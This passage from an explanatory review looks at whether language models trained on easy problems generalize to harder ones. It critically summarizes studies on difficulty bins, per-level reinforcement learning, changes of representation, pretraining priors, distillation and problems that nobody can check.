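Kordi and colleagues think that human ratings made the earlier results look too good, since many questions that people find hard are easy for models. This is plausible, but difficulty ratings based on model performance are also biased. A question with a wrong official answer will tend to land in the hardest bin, because capable models' correct answers are marked wrong. The bins held only 76 to about 1,200 questions each, so some of the training may have been too brief to teach much at any level. Here too, nobody knows which questions the models had seen in pretraining.

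No question belongs to two bins, so the weight ratio between any two bins is zero if one compares whole questions. Training on one bin still improved performance on neighbouring bins, so they must share something smaller than a whole question, perhaps a topic or a method of solution, as in the theorem about overlap on the relevant features. Nobody has measured that overlap for these benchmarks. The failures on distant bins don't contradict any generalization bound, because a bound computed from the easiest bin covers only new questions from that bin.

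### Reinforcement learning on one level at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, had an AI model sort competition problems into five levels by the kind of reasoning they require. Level 1 needs one or two basic rules, and level 5 needs reasoning from axioms. They used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 models on one level at a time. The table gives the models' accuracy on level 5 test questions.

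| Trained on | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.5% | 50.0% |
| Level 1 | 32.5% | 50.0% |
| Level 2 | 35.0% | 47.5% |
| Level 3 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Level 4 | 47.5% | 55.0% |
| Level 5 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

By Hase and colleagues' measure, the smaller model recovered 40% of the gap from level 1 problems and 90% from level 3 problems. The larger model had almost no gap to recover. All of these scores are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 questions per level, so a ten-point difference would be only four questions. The researchers also used this test to choose which version of each model to keep. On another set of level 5 problems, apparently five times as large, the smaller model's score fell from 43.5% to 41.0% after training on level 1, and the larger model's stayed at 52.0%.

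Chen and colleagues emphasize that the 7-billion-weight model scored 94.5% on level 1 after training on level 5, but only 52.0% on level 5 after training on level 1. The untrained model already scored 95.5% and 52.0% on those levels, so this comparison is weak evidence of what training did. The same caution applies to the *generalization gap* in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), defined as accuracy at the trained difficulties minus accuracy at greater ones. The untrained models in that study also did worse on harder problems, so they would show a gap too.

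Including hard problems in training can even do harm. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) compared two versions of a model with 1.5 billion weights, one trained on levels 1 to 3 of a mathematics benchmark and the other on all five levels. The first solved 29.0% of the level 4 problems, and the second solved 12.5%. Training on the easy set also worked better than training on a random selection of the same size from all levels. One likely reason is that the reinforcement learning method used compares several answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question when every answer is wrong. Kordi and colleagues, however, cite an earlier study in which the hardest examples worked best. Both results make sense if the most useful problems are those a model solves some of the time, which are easy problems for a weak model and hard ones for a strong model.

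### Larger problems and unfamiliar forms

Some problems are harder only because they are bigger. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) asked models for the shortest time needed to finish a task when some of its steps can run in parallel. Each plan is a graph of steps, and the answer is the length of its longest path. They measured complexity by counting the graph's nodes and connections. After training on 802 plans of complexity 14 or lower, models also improved on more complex plans with three of the four training methods. The exception was training on answers without reasoning.

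Models did much worse when the form of the problem changed. Those trained on plans written as graphs or computer code improved little or not at all on the same kind of plan in ordinary language, and sometimes got worse. A small model scored 53.8% on plans in ordinary language after 40 training steps on such plans. A model that had 40 further steps on graphs scored 43.1%. After training on graphs alone, the model tended to add up the times of all the steps in a plan, which is right only if none of them can run in parallel. The plans in ordinary language were no more complex than the graphs and could be solved by the same method, but the model did not transfer it.

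*Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that models trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with three rotations also solved cubes scrambled with four and five. The harder cubes take more moves, but most of the solution is familiar, because one correct move reduces a four-rotation scramble to a three-rotation one.

Language models may have been trained on such puzzles during pretraining, so networks without pretraining are a cleaner test. In *DART*, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that apply the same block of computation repeatedly. They trained the networks on small mazes, for instance, and tested them on larger ones, counting a problem as harder if its shortest solution is longer. Such networks can solve harder problems than those in training if they run for more rounds. This is extrapolation in the full sense, and it relies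 on the assumption that a harder problem needs more of the same steps. In early versions, too many rounds made the answers worse, and researchers later had to change the networks' design and training to limit this.

The assumption fails when the harder problem requires the parts to interact in a new way. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared training on separate skills with training on tasks that combine them, for the same number of steps. Practising the separate skills often improved them but did not reliably improve the combined tasks. Practising the combined tasks usually improved both or preserved the separate skills. Training on sums without carries is practice on separate skills, because each column is a separate skill and the columns interact through carries.

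### What the pretrained model already knew

Suppose a pretrained language model is fine-tuned on carry-free sums and then correctly adds 27 and 35. The carry-free sums cannot have taught it to carry, but its pretraining data contained many sums with carries. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the pretrained model is part of the prior, so its success shows that the prior already favoured the right rule for this problem.

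A prior of this kind helps only when hard problems follow familiar rules. Chen and colleagues rewrote mathematics problems, replacing a standard rule in each with an explicitly stated made-up one, such as adding before multiplying. The larger model solved 74.8% of the ordinary problems and 41.2% of the rewritten ones. A few of the rewritten problems were ambiguous or unsolvable, but too few to explain such a drop. In the examples they examined, the model applied the usual rule instead of the stated one, so a model like this would do poorly at the arithmetic of the imaginary islanders who never carry.

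*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled pretraining to find out how much it contributes, using artificial problems and measuring difficulty by the number of operations in a solution. Reinforcement learning had its largest effect when problems with 7 to 10 operations made up about 20% of the pretraining data. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, it raised the share that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts by more than 22 percentage points. It added little when pretraining already covered the intermediate problems well. The models could therefore solve problems with more operations than those in their pretraining data, but they did best when they had some experience with the components.

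A model can also acquire knowledge of hard problems from another model through *on-policy distillation*, the kind of teacher-student training that Zhu and colleagues used. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared training on 25,000 mathematics problems that the teacher always solved, 25,000 that it never solved, and 25,000 chosen at random. Students trained on each set reached nearly the same average accuracy on six benchmarks. Even grade-school word problems gave more than 80% of the usual improvement. Easy problems work well here because training on them transfers reasoning habits that the teacher acquired elsewhere. People who can solve only the easy problems cannot provide such a teacher.

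### The same score on short inputs

Like the bracket networks described earlier, networks with equal success in training can perform very differently on harder inputs. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* trained about 15 copies of each network design, with different random seeds, on each of 13 tasks such as addition and multiplication, and counted a copy as passing if its error was below 1%. With the standard design at medium size, 99% of the copies passed on the training data, but only 53% passed on much longer inputs. A version that used one set of weights from the start passed less often in training (77%) but more often on long inputs (62%). A version with batch normalization, a common technique for stabilizing training, had the highest pass rate of the three in training (100%) and the lowest on long inputs (24%).

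It is also hard to guess which rule a network will find. *Shattered Compositionality* reports that small transformers learned to add four numbers from the highest digit down, the reverse of the school method, even when they had to write the units digit first. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit of the answers with a random digit, the networks failed to learn the lower digits, even though those don't depend on the thousands digit in the school method. The school method's short description is therefore weak evidence that a network will learn it.

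### Problems that nobody can check

Researchers can score such experiments only on hard problems with known answers, and this selection favours the models. People who have solved a problem have probably also written about the methods it needs, and a language model may have been trained on that writing. Hase and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific ones, where almost no amount of human effort yields reliable labels. They recommend test questions that are private or newer than the pretraining data. This would keep models from having memorized the answers, but researchers would still be limited to questions that people can answer.

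Even if training on easy problems had worked in every experiment so far, it might not work on problems nobody can check. Concluding that it will requires assuming that those problems relate to the easy ones in the same way as the harder problems in the experiments did, which the experiments can't test.
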